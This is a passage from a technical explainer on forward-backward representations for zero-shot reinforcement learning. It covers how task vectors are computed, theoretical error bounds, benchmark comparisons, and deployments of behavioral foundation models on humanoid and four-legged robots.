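The left side is the discounted total of $B$ that the policy will collect, which is the definition of successor features with $B$ as the features. If $B$ is normalised, the matrix on the right is the identity, so $F$ is the successor features of $B$. The two ways of calculating the task vector then also agree, because the solution from regression on the features, $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[Br]$, reduces to the FB average $\mathbb{E}[Br]$.

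FB drops the separate step of choosing features. The training rule for successor features accepts any $\varphi$, including a useless one. If $\varphi$ is 0 in every state, $\psi = 0$ satisfies its equation, but the only reward the agent can represent is zero everywhere. As Touati and colleagues point out, FB cannot collapse this way, because $F = B = 0$ would mean the agent spends no time anywhere. The loss favours features that help predict where the agent will go. If a designer fixes $B$ in advance and trains only $F$, the result is essentially successor features.

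In continuous spaces, FB still has exact guarantees only for rewards that are weighted sums of the $d$ features in $B$. But a developer can cover more rewards by increasing $d$, without having to think of more features.

The developer still decides what information $B$ receives. Touati and Ollivier recommend restricting it when later rewards will depend on only part of the state. For example, if $B$ receives only the agent's position, the specifier can use any function of position as a reward, such as 1 inside a ring-shaped region and 0 elsewhere. With successor features, someone would have to include a suitable feature for that region. Restricting $B$ makes training easier, because the agent has to predict only its future position, not the whole scene. But the specifier then cannot reward anything that depends on more than position.

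### Ways to set the task vector

Once training is over, giving the agent an objective means giving it a task vector. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) calls this prompting, by analogy with language models. The specifier can start from several kinds of description:

| What the specifier supplies | Task vector |
|---|---|
| A rule $r(s)$ | Average of $r(s)B(s)$ over stored training states |
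| States with scores | Average of score × $B(s)$ over those states |
| A goal state $g$ | $B(g)$ |
| A choice of two goals, $g_0$ or $g_1$ | $B(g_0) + B(g_1)$ |
| A goal $g$ and forbidden states $f_1, \dots, f_k$ | $B(g) - \lambda\sum_i B(f_i)$ |
| A demonstration | Average of $B(s)$ over the demonstrated states |

A reward written as a rule is the simplest case if the training data are still available, because a program can apply the rule to every stored state. If only an outside process, such as a person or a sensor, can score states, whoever specifies the reward needs a sample of scored states. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 per task in their tests.

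The scored states have to be distributed like the training data. Suppose 80% of the samples in the three-state environment come from $s_2$ and 10% from each of the other states. With the reward $(2,-2,1)$, the plain average is $(0.2, -0.2, 0.8)$ instead of $(0.67, -0.67, 0.33)$. The agent then goes to $s_2$ and earns 2, even though every score was correct and staying at $s_0$ would have earned 4.

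Touati and Ollivier give a correction. If $\rho'$ is the distribution of the scored states, the task vector should be

$$z = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[BB^\top\right]\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}\left[BB^\top\right]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}\left[rB\right].$$

In the example, this restores the right answer exactly. The first matrix depends only on the training data, so the developer can calculate it once and delete the data. If the features in $B$ cannot express the reward exactly, the corrected vector is an approximation.

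Having too few samples causes a different problem, because a perfect agent would treat every unscored state as having a reward of 0. Touati and Ollivier suggest first fitting a reward model to the samples, then using it to score the stored training states. A smaller $d$ also helps, because an agent with fewer features cannot distinguish individual states as sharply.

**Goals and forbidden states.** To send the agent to a state, the specifier needs only that state's $B$. The formula also multiplies $B$ by $\rho(g)$, but scaling a reward doesn't change the best policy. With several states, each state's factor does matter, because it affects how much that state counts relative to the others. For forbidden states, $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and also has to make up for the unknown data shares. The penalty is part of the objective, so the next specifier can leave it out.

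**Demonstrations.** Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, showed how an FB agent can imitate an expert. Their simplest method rewards each state in proportion to how often the expert visited it, divided by how often it appears in the training data. In the formula for $z_r$, the training-data frequencies cancel, leaving the average of $B$ over the demonstration. The method doesn't require a record of the expert's actions.

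They tested it on 21 tasks in four simulated environments (a maze, two walkers with two legs and one with four), with one demonstration per task. They scored the imitator by the reward it earned, as a percentage of the expert's.

| Method | Average score | Time to learn from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions (behavioural cloning) | 30.9% | 3 h 14 min |
| Best conventional method tested | 70.0% | 7 h 3 min |
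| FB, average of $B$ | 68.8% | under 5 seconds |

The times don't include pretraining, which FB needs once for each environment. The experts were reinforcement learning agents trained on the tasks' rewards. This probably suits FB, since all its policies are meant to be optimal for some reward, while a human demonstrator may not be optimising anything so simple.

Averaging also discards the order of the states. Pirotta and colleagues found this harmless in their tests, where each state included speeds as well as positions and so carried some information about what came next. Losing the order would matter for an expert who cycles through several poses, because the agent may get as much reward by holding one of them.

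For such cases, they change the task vector as the agent moves. At each step, they set it to $B$ of the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration, and the agent heads for that state. This raised the average score over the same 21 tasks to 76.6%. They also had a simulated walker follow sequences of yoga poses that changed every 100 steps, which no single task vector could produce. On this test, FB scored 49.5, about the same as an agent trained only to reach goals (50.8). With this method, the agent can only follow the one recording it is given, and it has no instructions once the recording ends.

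Pirotta and colleagues also searched for the $z$ whose policy best matches the demonstration. One version, which searches for the policy most likely to have produced the expert's actions, took about a minute and scored 68.2%, no better than the simple average.

### The 2021 experiments

Touati and Ollivier tested FB in four environments:

- a grid maze of 11 × 11 cells, divided into four rooms;
- a continuous maze with walls, where each move is slightly random;
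- FetchReach, a simulated robot arm that has to bring its gripper to a point in space;
- the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent receives images of the screen and has to reach any of 148 positions without being caught by a monster.

$B$ received only the gripper's position for the arm and only the player's position for Ms. Pac-Man. $F$ received the full state, so the agent could still learn to avoid monsters. But a specifier could not ask it to chase one, because the player's position, the only input to $B$, doesn't show where the monsters are.

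In the mazes, the agents gathered data by moving at random. In the other two environments, they followed their current policies for randomly chosen task vectors but took a random action 20% of the time. Each agent trained for 800,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds.

The researchers first compared FB with agents trained only to reach goals with deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard method. FB did better as $d$ increased, and with the best $d$ it matched them. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN learned nothing until the researchers added hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. Even without it, FB learned faster than DQN did with it. When $d$ was too small, the FB agent became imprecise. In the grid maze with $d = 25$, it often stopped right next to its goal.

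The other tests used objectives that cannot be given to a goal-reaching agent. Besides the forbidden-places task described earlier, the agents had to reach the nearer of two equally good targets, with $z = B(g_0) + B(g_1)$. A goal-reaching agent cannot do this by adding its scores for the two targets, because each score assumes a different policy and the agent can follow only one.

The three-state environment shows how badly this can go. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let both $s_1$ and $s_2$ be targets. If the agent goes straight to $s_1$, it spends a discounted total of 10 steps there, and if it waits one step first, it spends 9. The same is true of $s_2$, but an agent that enters one of these states can never reach the other.

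| First action at $s_0$ | Score for target $s_1$ | Score for target $s_2$ | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ (wait) | 9 | 9 | **18** | 9 |
| $a_1$ (go to $s_1$) | 10 | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| $a_2$ (go to $s_2$) | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

An agent that adds the scores waits, because waiting keeps both targets within reach. It faces the same choice at every step, so it waits forever and earns nothing. An exact FB agent instead adds the two $B$'s and runs the policy for the combined task vector. $F$ describes what that one policy will do, so the resulting scores are the true values in the last column, and the agent goes to one of the targets.

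In both mazes and in Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier also placed a small reward near the agent and a larger one further away. For these objectives too, the only evidence is example paths. In the forbidden-places example from Ms. Pac-Man, the agent reached its target but took a longer route because a monster appeared in its way.

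## Do these agents really optimise any reward?

The FB theorem guarantees an optimal policy for every bounded reward if $F$ and $B$ satisfy its two conditions exactly, but trained networks satisfy them only approximately. How much reward an agent loses as a result depends on the size of the error, the length of the task vector and the data it learned from.

### How much error the guarantee tolerates

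Touati and Ollivier extend the theorem to imperfect networks. Take a reward $r$ with task vector $z_r$, and suppose that for every starting state and action, the error in the predicted ratio is at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\left|\,F(s,a,z_r)^\top B(s') - \frac{M^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a,s')}{\rho(s')}\,\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

The return of $\pi_{z_r}$ then falls short of the best possible return by at most

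$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max|r|}{1-\gamma}.$$

So the bound guarantees a small loss only if the error is very small. With a discount factor of 0.98, a policy's discounted time adds up to $1/(1-0.98) = 50$, so the true ratio averages 50 over the data. An error of 1% of that average means $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the bound then allows a loss of $3 \times 0.5 / 0.02 = 75$. The best possible return is 50, so even an agent that earned nothing would satisfy the bound. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum return, the error would have to be below 0.07%.

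A 1% error can lose all the reward, so the proof is not simply wasteful. Suppose a robot can press a button at each of 50 steps and earns 1 per press. If its current policy is never to press, then pressing once and returning to that policy is worth 1, and not pressing is worth 0. Errors of 0.5 in opposite directions, each 1% of the maximum total of 50, make the two look equally good. The robot may then never press, and earn 0 instead of 50. Errors would have to line up this badly at every step, which is unlikely in practice, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

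In a continuous space, a robot with predictable dynamics moves to one exact next state, so its successor measure has spikes that $F^\top B$ cannot reproduce, and $\varepsilon$ may never become small. Touati and Ollivier therefore prove a second version of the bound that tolerates blurred predictions. It covers only rewards that change gradually from state to state, which excludes a penalty that starts abruptly at the edge of a forbidden area. They also expect a short task vector to preserve the large-scale pattern of a reward and blur its local detail, which is consistent with the maze agent stopping right next to its goal.

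### The 2022 benchmark

The bound is a poor guide to typical performance, so most of the evidence comes from tests. Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2022. They compared FB with ten versions of successor features, each of which obtained its features differently, on 13 simulated tasks, using three datasets and ten random seeds. They measured all the methods against TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning method trained with the rewards.

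FB reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on the best dataset. The next-best method used Laplacian eigenfunctions, features that change slowly as the agent moves (such as the sine and cosine on the ring). Most other ways of obtaining features gave inconsistent results.

This was good evidence that one pretrained agent can handle a range of ordinary tasks, but weaker evidence that it can optimise any reward. The 13 tasks were ones that researchers find natural, such as walking and running, and they are a tiny and unusually well-behaved sample of all possible rewards.

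### Why a short task vector loses some rewards

Zheng and colleagues asked in February 2026 when an exact FB representation can exist. They let rewards depend on actions as well as states, so in an environment with $n$ state-action pairs, the successor measure of a policy is an $n \times n$ table. This table is always invertible, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. $F^\top B$ can have at most $d$ independent rows, so an exact match needs $d \ge n$.

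With three states and three actions, $d$ must be at least 9. If rewards depend only on the state, 3 is enough, which is why the three-number $B$ used earlier was exact. A robot has infinitely many possible states, so no finite $d$ is enough. A larger network doesn't solve this, because it still outputs only $d$ numbers.

We can see what goes wrong by shortening $B$ in the three-state environment to two numbers, with $(1,0)$ for $s_0$ and $(0,1)$ for both $s_1$ and $s_2$. The states are equally common in the data and the discount factor is 0.5, as before.

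| Reward for $(s_0,s_1,s_2)$ | Task vector | What the agent does at $s_0$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1,1)$ | $(0,\tfrac23)$ | Goes to $s_1$ or $s_2$ | $a_1$ or $a_2$ |
| $(0,1,0)$ | $(0,\tfrac13)$ | Goes to $s_1$ or $s_2$ | $a_1$ |
| $(0,1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ | Scores every action 0 | $a_1$ |

In the second row, the agent cannot tell the rewarded state from the worthless one next to it. In the third, the reward has disappeared. Multiplying that reward by 1,000 would raise the true value of the best action from 2 to 2,000, but the agent's estimate would stay at 0. Zheng and colleagues use this scaling argument to prove that, whenever $d$ is too small, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted value.

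That result is consistent with the 2021 bound, because the bound also grows with the size of the reward. In this example $\varepsilon$ is at least 2, because $F^\top B$ has to give the same prediction for $s_1$ and $s_2$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the bound allows a loss of 12, although returns can only range from −2 to 2. Both results hold, but neither gives a useful guarantee for this reward.

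The 2026 paper also does not refute the original theorem, which only describes what follows if the two conditions hold. Touati and Ollivier had proved that exact representations exist in finite environments when $d$ is at least the number of state-action pairs, although Zheng and colleagues write that earlier work assumed their existence. Zheng and colleagues add that this condition on $d$ is also necessary. Touati and Ollivier called their own theorem "somewhat spurious" in continuous spaces and warned that an agent treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as 0.

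Increasing $d$ helped in the 2021 experiments, but Zheng and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they tried values from 25 to 512 with one-step FB, their simpler variant.

### Does training reach the right answer?

Even with a long enough task vector, training still has to find the right $F$ and $B$. When the policy is fixed, the standard update in reinforcement learning is a *contraction*, which means it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$. Repeating it therefore leads to the same answer from any starting point.

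Zheng and colleagues prove that the FB update is not a contraction. Rotating any $F$ and $B$ in the same way doesn't change their product, which is the estimate of the successor measure, so the distance between the estimates before and after the rotation is zero. But the policy maximises $F^\top z$, and rotating $F$ without rotating $z$ can change which action it picks. The two estimates may therefore differ after one update, which a contraction would not allow.

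The proof rules out the usual argument for convergence, but Zheng and colleagues leave open whether training fails. The counterexample is also fairly mild, since rotating $z$ along with $F$ and $B$ would restore the original policies.

They then trained FB in the three-state environment for 100,000 steps. The conditions were favourable, because the task vector was long enough ($d = 9$) and the training target was the exact successor measure of the current policy. FB's error in the predicted ratio still levelled off at about 0.04, and its policies stayed slightly different from the optimal ones, with a divergence of about 0.01 (0 would mean identical). Other learning rates, other network designs and a five-state ring gave the same pattern. One-step FB's errors all fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps.

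The comparison favoured one-step FB, which only had to fit a single fixed table and whose $F$ was a plain matrix. In ordinary FB, $F$ was a small neural network that had to fit a different table for every possible task vector. Some of the gap probably comes from this harder problem rather than from the circular training. FB's remaining errors were also small, so the experiment shows only that the agent is not quite optimal in a tiny environment.

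### One-step FB on larger tasks

One-step FB's loss takes the next action from the data instead of from the current policy. Even a perfectly trained agent therefore makes only one round of improvement on the policy that collected the data, which may not reach the optimum.

Zheng and colleagues tested this method in ten simulated domains with four or five tasks each. They reimplemented all the methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. The last column below gives the best of five other methods, all of which learn features first and then train successor features or a similar agent on them. Only HILP, ICVF and TD-JEPA appear in that column.

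| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Average return (maximum 1,000)* | | | |
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | **619** (ICVF) |
| Cheetah | 271 | **378** | 187 (ICVF) |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | **645** | 546 (ICVF) |
| *Average return (maximum 250)* | | | |
| Robot arm, reaching | 10 | 22 | **23** (ICVF) |
| *Success rate (%)* | | | |
| Ant robot, large maze | 25 | 30 | **34** (HILP) |
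| Ant robot, maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | **29** (ICVF) |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | **30** (HILP) |
| Drawer, window and cube | 6 | 8 | **19** (HILP) |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | **14** | 13 (TD-JEPA) |
| Drawer, window and cube, from images | 13 | **16** | 11 (TD-JEPA) |

One-step FB beat FB in eight of the ten domains, though several of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The paper reports the average improvement as both 24% and 1.4×. The 1.4× matches the plain average of the ten ratios between the two methods' scores, which is 1.43. Two large ratios, from the four-legged robot and the arm, account for much of that improvement, and the average of the other eight is 1.18. The paper doesn't explain the 24%, which matches neither the mean nor the median of the ratios.

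The absolute scores matter more for the claim that these agents can optimise any reward. In the maze and object-handling domains, no method succeeded more than 34% of the time. FB moved a cube to its target in 2% of attempts. A specifier can write "put the cube there" as a reward, and the agent will produce a policy for it, but that policy will usually fail to put the cube there.

### Other ways to learn the features

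Several rival methods keep the task vector and change how the agent learns its features.

HILP learns to place each state in feature space so that the straight-line distance between two states matches the number of steps from one to the other. ICVF trains in a similar way, but predicts how likely the agent is to pass through one state while heading for another. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, HILP did best at moving objects and in the large maze. They suggest that learning distances helps there because each task is to reach a goal. HILP was weaker on the cheetah, where the tasks reward speed.

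TD-JEPA predicts features instead of states. One network summarises the current state, a second provides the features that define tasks, and a third predicts the total of those features that a policy will collect. The networks learn together from these predictions, without estimating how often the policy visits each state. In the same tests, TD-JEPA scored higher than FB in four domains and lower in five.

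*Proto Successor Measure* (PSM) learns features from a class of policies that the developer defines explicitly, whereas FB's features depend on policies that are still changing.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether features need to depend on policies. Their method, RLDP, learns features by predicting those of the next few states from the current state and the recorded actions. With this objective alone, the features of different states became increasingly similar during training, which shrinks the set of rewards a specifier can express. To prevent this, they added a term that keeps the features uncorrelated, much like the normalisation of $B$ in FB. The features then stay fixed while the agent learns its policies.

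They compared the methods on 16 tasks, with 512 features each. These are the averages over the four tasks for each robot, out of 1,000:

| Features | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot | Point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 198 | 128 | 171 | 183 |
| FB | **764** | 377 | 554 | 610 |
| PSM | 712 | 434 | 546 | 629 |
| RLDP | 624 | **436** | **613** | **671** |

Learned features clearly beat random ones, but the three learned methods are within 2% of each other when averaged over the whole table. The best method depends on the robot, and often on the task. RLDP was also competitive with the others on 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid, though every method did poorly on some tasks, such as crawling.

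The FB scores here cast some doubt on one-step FB's advantage. Jajoo and colleagues tested FB on the same walker, cheetah and four-legged robot tasks as Zheng and colleagues, with data from the same exploration method. Their FB agent scored 764, 377 and 554, while Zheng and colleagues' scored 400, 271 and 246. Against the higher scores, one-step FB would be far behind on the walker, level on the cheetah and ahead only on the four-legged robot. This isn't a direct comparison, because the two groups used different settings, including 512 features against 50 and more training steps. But if FB can score twice as much in one paper as in another, a 24% or even a 40% difference between two methods doesn't settle which is better.

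### What the data leave out

All these methods learn from recorded transitions, so a reward can only guide the agent towards or away from states in the data. Touati and Ollivier note that the FB theorem guarantees nothing unless the data cover every state the agent can reach. The task vector is an average over recorded states, so a state missing from the data contributes nothing to it. If a household robot's data contain no stairs, adding a reward of −100 for falling down them doesn't change the task vector.

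Actions missing from the data cause a different problem. During training, the agent has to predict what will happen after the action its current policy prefers, even if nobody tried that action in that state. No recorded outcome corrects the prediction, and because the policy is trained to choose actions with high predicted values, it tends to pick ones whose predicted values are too high.

The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the recorded actions. Zheng and colleagues found that this helped one-step FB in the maze and object-handling domains. In two of the locomotion domains, where an exploration program had collected varied data, removing the penalty multiplied scores by 1.6. The penalty protects the agent from its own errors by keeping it close to the recorded behaviour, which also limits the new behaviours a specifier can get.

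RLDP avoids part of this problem, because its features depend only on actions that occur in the data. Jajoo and colleagues tested it on six narrow datasets from three simulated robots, giving every method the same kind of penalty for unusual actions. RLDP beat all the others on five of the six. Its theoretical guarantee still depends on coverage, because the bound on its loss contains a factor for how differently the optimal policy and the learned one use states and actions, relative to how common these are in the data. If the optimal policy needs a manoeuvre that is not in the data, this factor can be infinite, in which case the bound no longer limits the loss.

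More varied data does not always help. In two ant mazes, Zheng and colleagues replaced the standard data with recordings of mostly aimless exploration, and both FB and one-step FB got worse. They attribute this to aimless recordings making the task vector noisier. Short fragments of useful routes did little harm and sometimes improved the results. The exploration data for the locomotion tasks did not have this effect either, so whether a dataset is good enough seems to depend on the tasks as well as its coverage.

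The data also limit the agent to one set of dynamics. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 9 × 9 grid whose cells they could rearrange, so that the same move led to different places in different versions. They used whichever of FB and TD-JEPA did better. The agents adapted to new rewards when they had trained on one arrangement, but their performance collapsed when they had trained on several, because they had no way to tell which arrangement they were in.

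The same effect was milder in a simulated humanoid. Grigsby and colleagues trained one agent under normal conditions and another under varying wind and gravity, then measured how closely each followed recorded human motions. The second agent's joint-position error was 132.7 within the range of conditions used for its training, compared with 117.2 for the first agent under normal conditions. Adding a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience reduced the second agent's error to 121.5.

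### What "any reward" means in practice

A specifier can enter any reward, but an FB agent responds to only part of it. With a normalised $B$, every reward splits into two pieces:

$$r(s) = B(s)^\top z_r + e(s), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[e(s)B(s)\right] = 0 .$$

The first piece is the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the reward over the training data. The second, $e$, is the remainder, which has no effect on the task vector. Two rewards that differ only in $e$ produce the same behaviour, even if one forbids something the other allows. "Any reward" therefore means any reward close to a weighted sum of the features in $B$, in an environment like the one in the data, and for behaviour the data cover well enough to learn.

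A developer can measure $e$ before running the agent by checking how well $B(s)^\top z_r$ reproduces the reward on recorded states. But a good average fit can miss a rare, severe penalty. Suppose a reward is 1 in half of the recorded states, −10 in one state out of every 10,000, and 0 elsewhere. The penalty makes up only about 2% of the reward's average squared value, so a task vector could capture about 98% of the reward by that measure and leave out the penalty entirely. A specifier would often state a safety requirement as this kind of penalty, which is among the easiest parts of a reward for this method to lose.

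## How far has the method got with physical robots?

A walking robot poses two problems that don't arise in simpler benchmarks. First, most sequences of joint commands make a humanoid fall, so an agent that explores at random mostly collects data of itself lying on the floor. Second, no simulator matches a real machine exactly, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on hardware. Researchers tackled the first problem by using recordings of human movement, and the second by changing how the policy trains and what it trains on.

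### Meta Motivo, a simulated human body

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) built Meta Motivo, a behavioral foundation model (a pretrained control model that produces many behaviours on request) for a simulated human skeleton. They report that plain FB tends to collapse to a few policies when its data cover the states poorly. Meta Motivo therefore collects its own data in the simulator as it trains, and an extra training term pulls its movements towards 29 hours of motion-capture recordings.

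The training program encodes each recorded motion as a task vector, in the same way as a demonstration. Another network, the discriminator, receives a state and a task vector and learns to distinguish recorded states from the agent's own. The agent earns a bonus for states that look recorded, and a critic $Q_D$ predicts the total bonus to come. The policy then looks for actions with a high value of

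$$F(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\, Q_D(s,a,z),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. Since the policy no longer maximises $F^\top z$ alone, the FB optimality theorem would not cover it even if $F$ and $B$ were exact. The first term still matters, because both reward and tracking scores fell when the researchers removed it.

They compared two sizes of the model with specialist agents, which trained separately for each reward, pose or motion:

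| Test | Specialists | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 rewards, average return | 250 | 152 | 180 |
| 50 target poses, success rate | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| 990 unseen motions, success rate | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The gap in reward probably overstates the gap in usefulness. When 50 people compared clips of the smaller Meta Motivo model and the specialists, they judged the two about equally successful at the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of these comparisons and the specialist more human-like in 4%.

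Meta Motivo takes about 12 seconds to turn a reward into a task vector and run a 300-step episode. A planner with access to the exact simulator scored 18% higher than the smaller model, but took at least 30 minutes per episode. Tirinzoni and colleagues also report weaknesses, including on ground movements and on tasks very different from the recordings.

### BFM-Zero, a real humanoid

BFM-Zero (Li et al., ICLR 2026) uses the same method on a Unitree G1. Lindahl (2025) reports in *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* that the Carnegie Mellon team was inspired by Meta Motivo and worked with its developers. The policy sends target positions to 29 joints 50 times a second. It trained entirely in simulation, with 2.4 hours of human motion adapted to the robot's body.

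Three changes help the method transfer to hardware. The first is to give the policy only what the robot's sensors provide and a short history of observations and actions. During training, $F$, $B$ and the critics still receive the full simulated state, including the speed of every body part, which the robot cannot measure. They can use this extra information because the robot needs only the policy network and a task vector while it moves.

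The researchers also varied friction and the masses of body parts in the simulation, added sensor noise and pushed the robot at random, so that the policy would not depend on one set of physical conditions. They added penalties for reaching joint limits, abrupt commands, self-contact and poor foot placement.

In simulation, removing the penalties barely changed the scores and sometimes improved them. On the real robot, Li and colleagues found that the policy without penalties was highly unstable, because it placed its feet less precisely and used large commands that the simulator modelled badly. A developer who relied on simulation scores could therefore have removed penalties that the robot needed to stay upright.

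BFM-Zero accepts rewards as prompts, as well as poses and motions, and the rewards can be simple. To make the robot walk forwards, Li and colleagues reward a head height of 1.2 m and a forward speed of 0.7 m/s. Rewarding both backward walking and wrist height makes the robot walk backwards with its arms raised.

The same reward can produce different behaviours, because the program estimates the task vector from a random sample of stored states, and a different sample can give a different vector. In one demonstration, the reward was for holding the left wrist between 0.6 and 0.8 m and the right wrist above 1 m. Five samples produced five poses that all met these conditions but differed in the legs and the right arm. In simulation, a few samples led to very poor performance on a simpler task, standing still.

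The robot followed walking, dancing, boxing and sports motions and moved between target poses. It also walked, sat, crouched and raised its arms when given rewards for those actions. When a researcher shoved it, it ran a few steps and regained its balance, and when someone pulled it to the ground, it stood up again. Lindahl reports that the team had not specifically trained the running response. But training did include random pushes, and 30% of episodes could start from a fallen position, so it covered recovery in general.

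For rewards and poses, the hardware evidence consists of selected demonstrations, without success rates. For motion tracking, Li and colleagues measured the real robot's error on two dances and four kinds of walking. It averaged 1.14, which is 42% higher than the 0.80 in a simulation with varied physics. They describe the difference as only 0.0117 radians per joint, roughly what you get by dividing it by 29, the number of joints. However, their error is the square root of the summed squares over the joints, so a typical error per joint is the total divided by $\sqrt{29}$, or about 12° on the robot and 9° in simulation.

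The changes that made deployment possible reduced performance more on reward tasks than on tracking. Across 24 rewards in simulation, the deployable version averaged 222 out of a possible 500, compared with 299 for a version with full information and fixed physics. Tracking performance fell by only about 2%. Li and colleagues suggest that small errors have a larger effect when a reward is given only in a narrow range of states, and that the varied physics may make the task vector harder to estimate.

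When the first task vector works badly, a program can search for a better one without changing the network. With a 4 kg load on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. After less than two minutes of search in simulation, a new task vector kept it standing for more than 15 seconds. Because it required a search, this is adaptation rather than zero-shot control, but it shows that the trained policy could already do the task and that the problem was the original task vector.

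### A four-legged robot without motion recordings

Large collections of motion data exist for humans but not for most robot bodies. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained an FB agent for a four-legged robot without such data and ran it on the physical robot. They describe this as the second use of FB on real robots.

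Hu and colleagues' first attempts show why exploration is difficult. When the agent practised random task vectors, its data became less varied over time and it learned to drag its feet along the ground. Adding a preference for more natural movement reduced the dragging but made exploration worse. They think this is because the preference favoured standing still.

They solved this by making the agent practise reaching states that it had rarely visited. If $q(s)$ is the estimated density of state $s$ in the data so far, the program picks practice goals with probability proportional to

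$$(q(s)+\epsilon)^{-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours rare states and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It then uses $B(s)$ as the task vector. With the same preference for natural movement, this worked better in simulation than the other exploration methods they tried, and the policies ran on the real robot without further training. So FB does not need recorded motion to work on hardware, at least for four-legged walking. The developers still shaped the behaviour by deciding which movements counted as natural.

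### Other models with the same name

Many behavioral foundation models are unrelated to FB. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models trained in several ways. The paper's own model is trained by *motion tracking*, in which the reward always measures how closely the robot follows a reference motion. After training, the specifier supplies target positions for all or some parts of the body. The model can follow many motions, but it has no step that turns an arbitrary reward into a policy.

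*OMG* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that accepts descriptions in words, audio or human motions. One network generates the movements a G1 robot should make over the next moments, and a separate tracker carries them out. A user can ask it to dance to a piece of music, which is difficult to express as a reward over body positions. But the generator learned to produce movements like those in its data, so a user cannot give it a score for every state and expect it to find the movements with the highest total. Gao, Yan and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* (2026) that even when such models accept free-form descriptions, their behaviour often relies on patterns they have already learned.

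The boundary is somewhat blurred. BeyondMimic, another model that Zeng and colleagues discuss, generates learned motions but steers them towards a task as it runs. FB humanoids also stay close to recorded movement because of the term that rewards human-like states. The difference is that an FB model can calculate a task vector for a reward even if no recording shows the required behaviour, although the resulting policy may be poor.

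### What improves with scale

The evidence that larger models and datasets help is stronger for tracking motions than for optimising rewards. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that larger networks made better use of additional motion data in tracking. Li and colleagues varied the network's size from 40 million to 680 million parameters and the amount of data from about one to nine hours. Tracking improved with network size on almost every dataset, while rewards improved only slightly. They trained each combination once, so small differences may be due to chance.

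The data also have to suit the tasks. Reward scores fell when Li and colleagues replaced their usual recordings with a larger collection that contained different motions. They suspect the original recordings were closer to the motions rewarded in the test.

Increasing the length of the task vectors from 32 to 512 numbers raised the average reward score from 214 to 307, but at 1,024 numbers the score fell to 252. On selected tasks, searching for better task vectors brought the 1,024-number model level with or ahead of the smaller ones. The larger model therefore contained good policies for these tasks, but the usual formula was worse at finding them.

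The largest datasets are for models that follow or generate motion. Zeng and colleagues used 102 million frames, or about 570 hours, and Huang and colleagues collected 1,175 hours. Zeng and colleagues argue that the robot also needs more simulated practice to learn from more recordings. With more of both and a new network design, their model reduced position error compared with existing controllers, by more than 10% when measured relative to the robot's body and 82% when measured relative to the room. These results are weak evidence of how well a larger FB model would optimise an unfamiliar reward.

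### Which models the public can use

Anyone can download the two main FB humanoid policies. Meta provides the weights of the 288-million-parameter Meta Motivo under a non-commercial licence, and Tirinzoni and colleagues released the code and simulated environment. LeCAR Lab's *BFM-Zero Checkpoints* provides the BFM-Zero weights. Li and colleagues published code, also for non-commercial use, for training, calculating task vectors and running the policy on a robot.

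The motion-tracking model from the July 2026 scaling study, ScaleBFM's *Scaling Behavior Foundation Models for Humanoid Robots*, is also public. It comes with test motions, and Hugging Face lists it under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The licences set different legal limits on use, but none of them changes which objectives a downloaded model will accept.

### What the robots can control

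BFM-Zero controls whole-body movement over short periods. It acts 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.98, so a reward one second away counts for 36% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for less than 1%. Li and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their settings. A single reward can make the robot walk or crouch, but it cannot make the robot give up reward for a minute to gain more later, so longer tasks need a person or program to keep changing the task vector.

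The objective can depend only on the robot's body. $B$ receives joint positions, speeds and similar measurements, all relative to the robot's current position and heading except for its height. A specifier can reward walking forwards but cannot reward reaching a particular place in the room. The specifier also cannot define a reward in terms of a door or a person, because nothing in the input represents them. The robot can perform boxing movements, but a person or another program would have to aim them at something.

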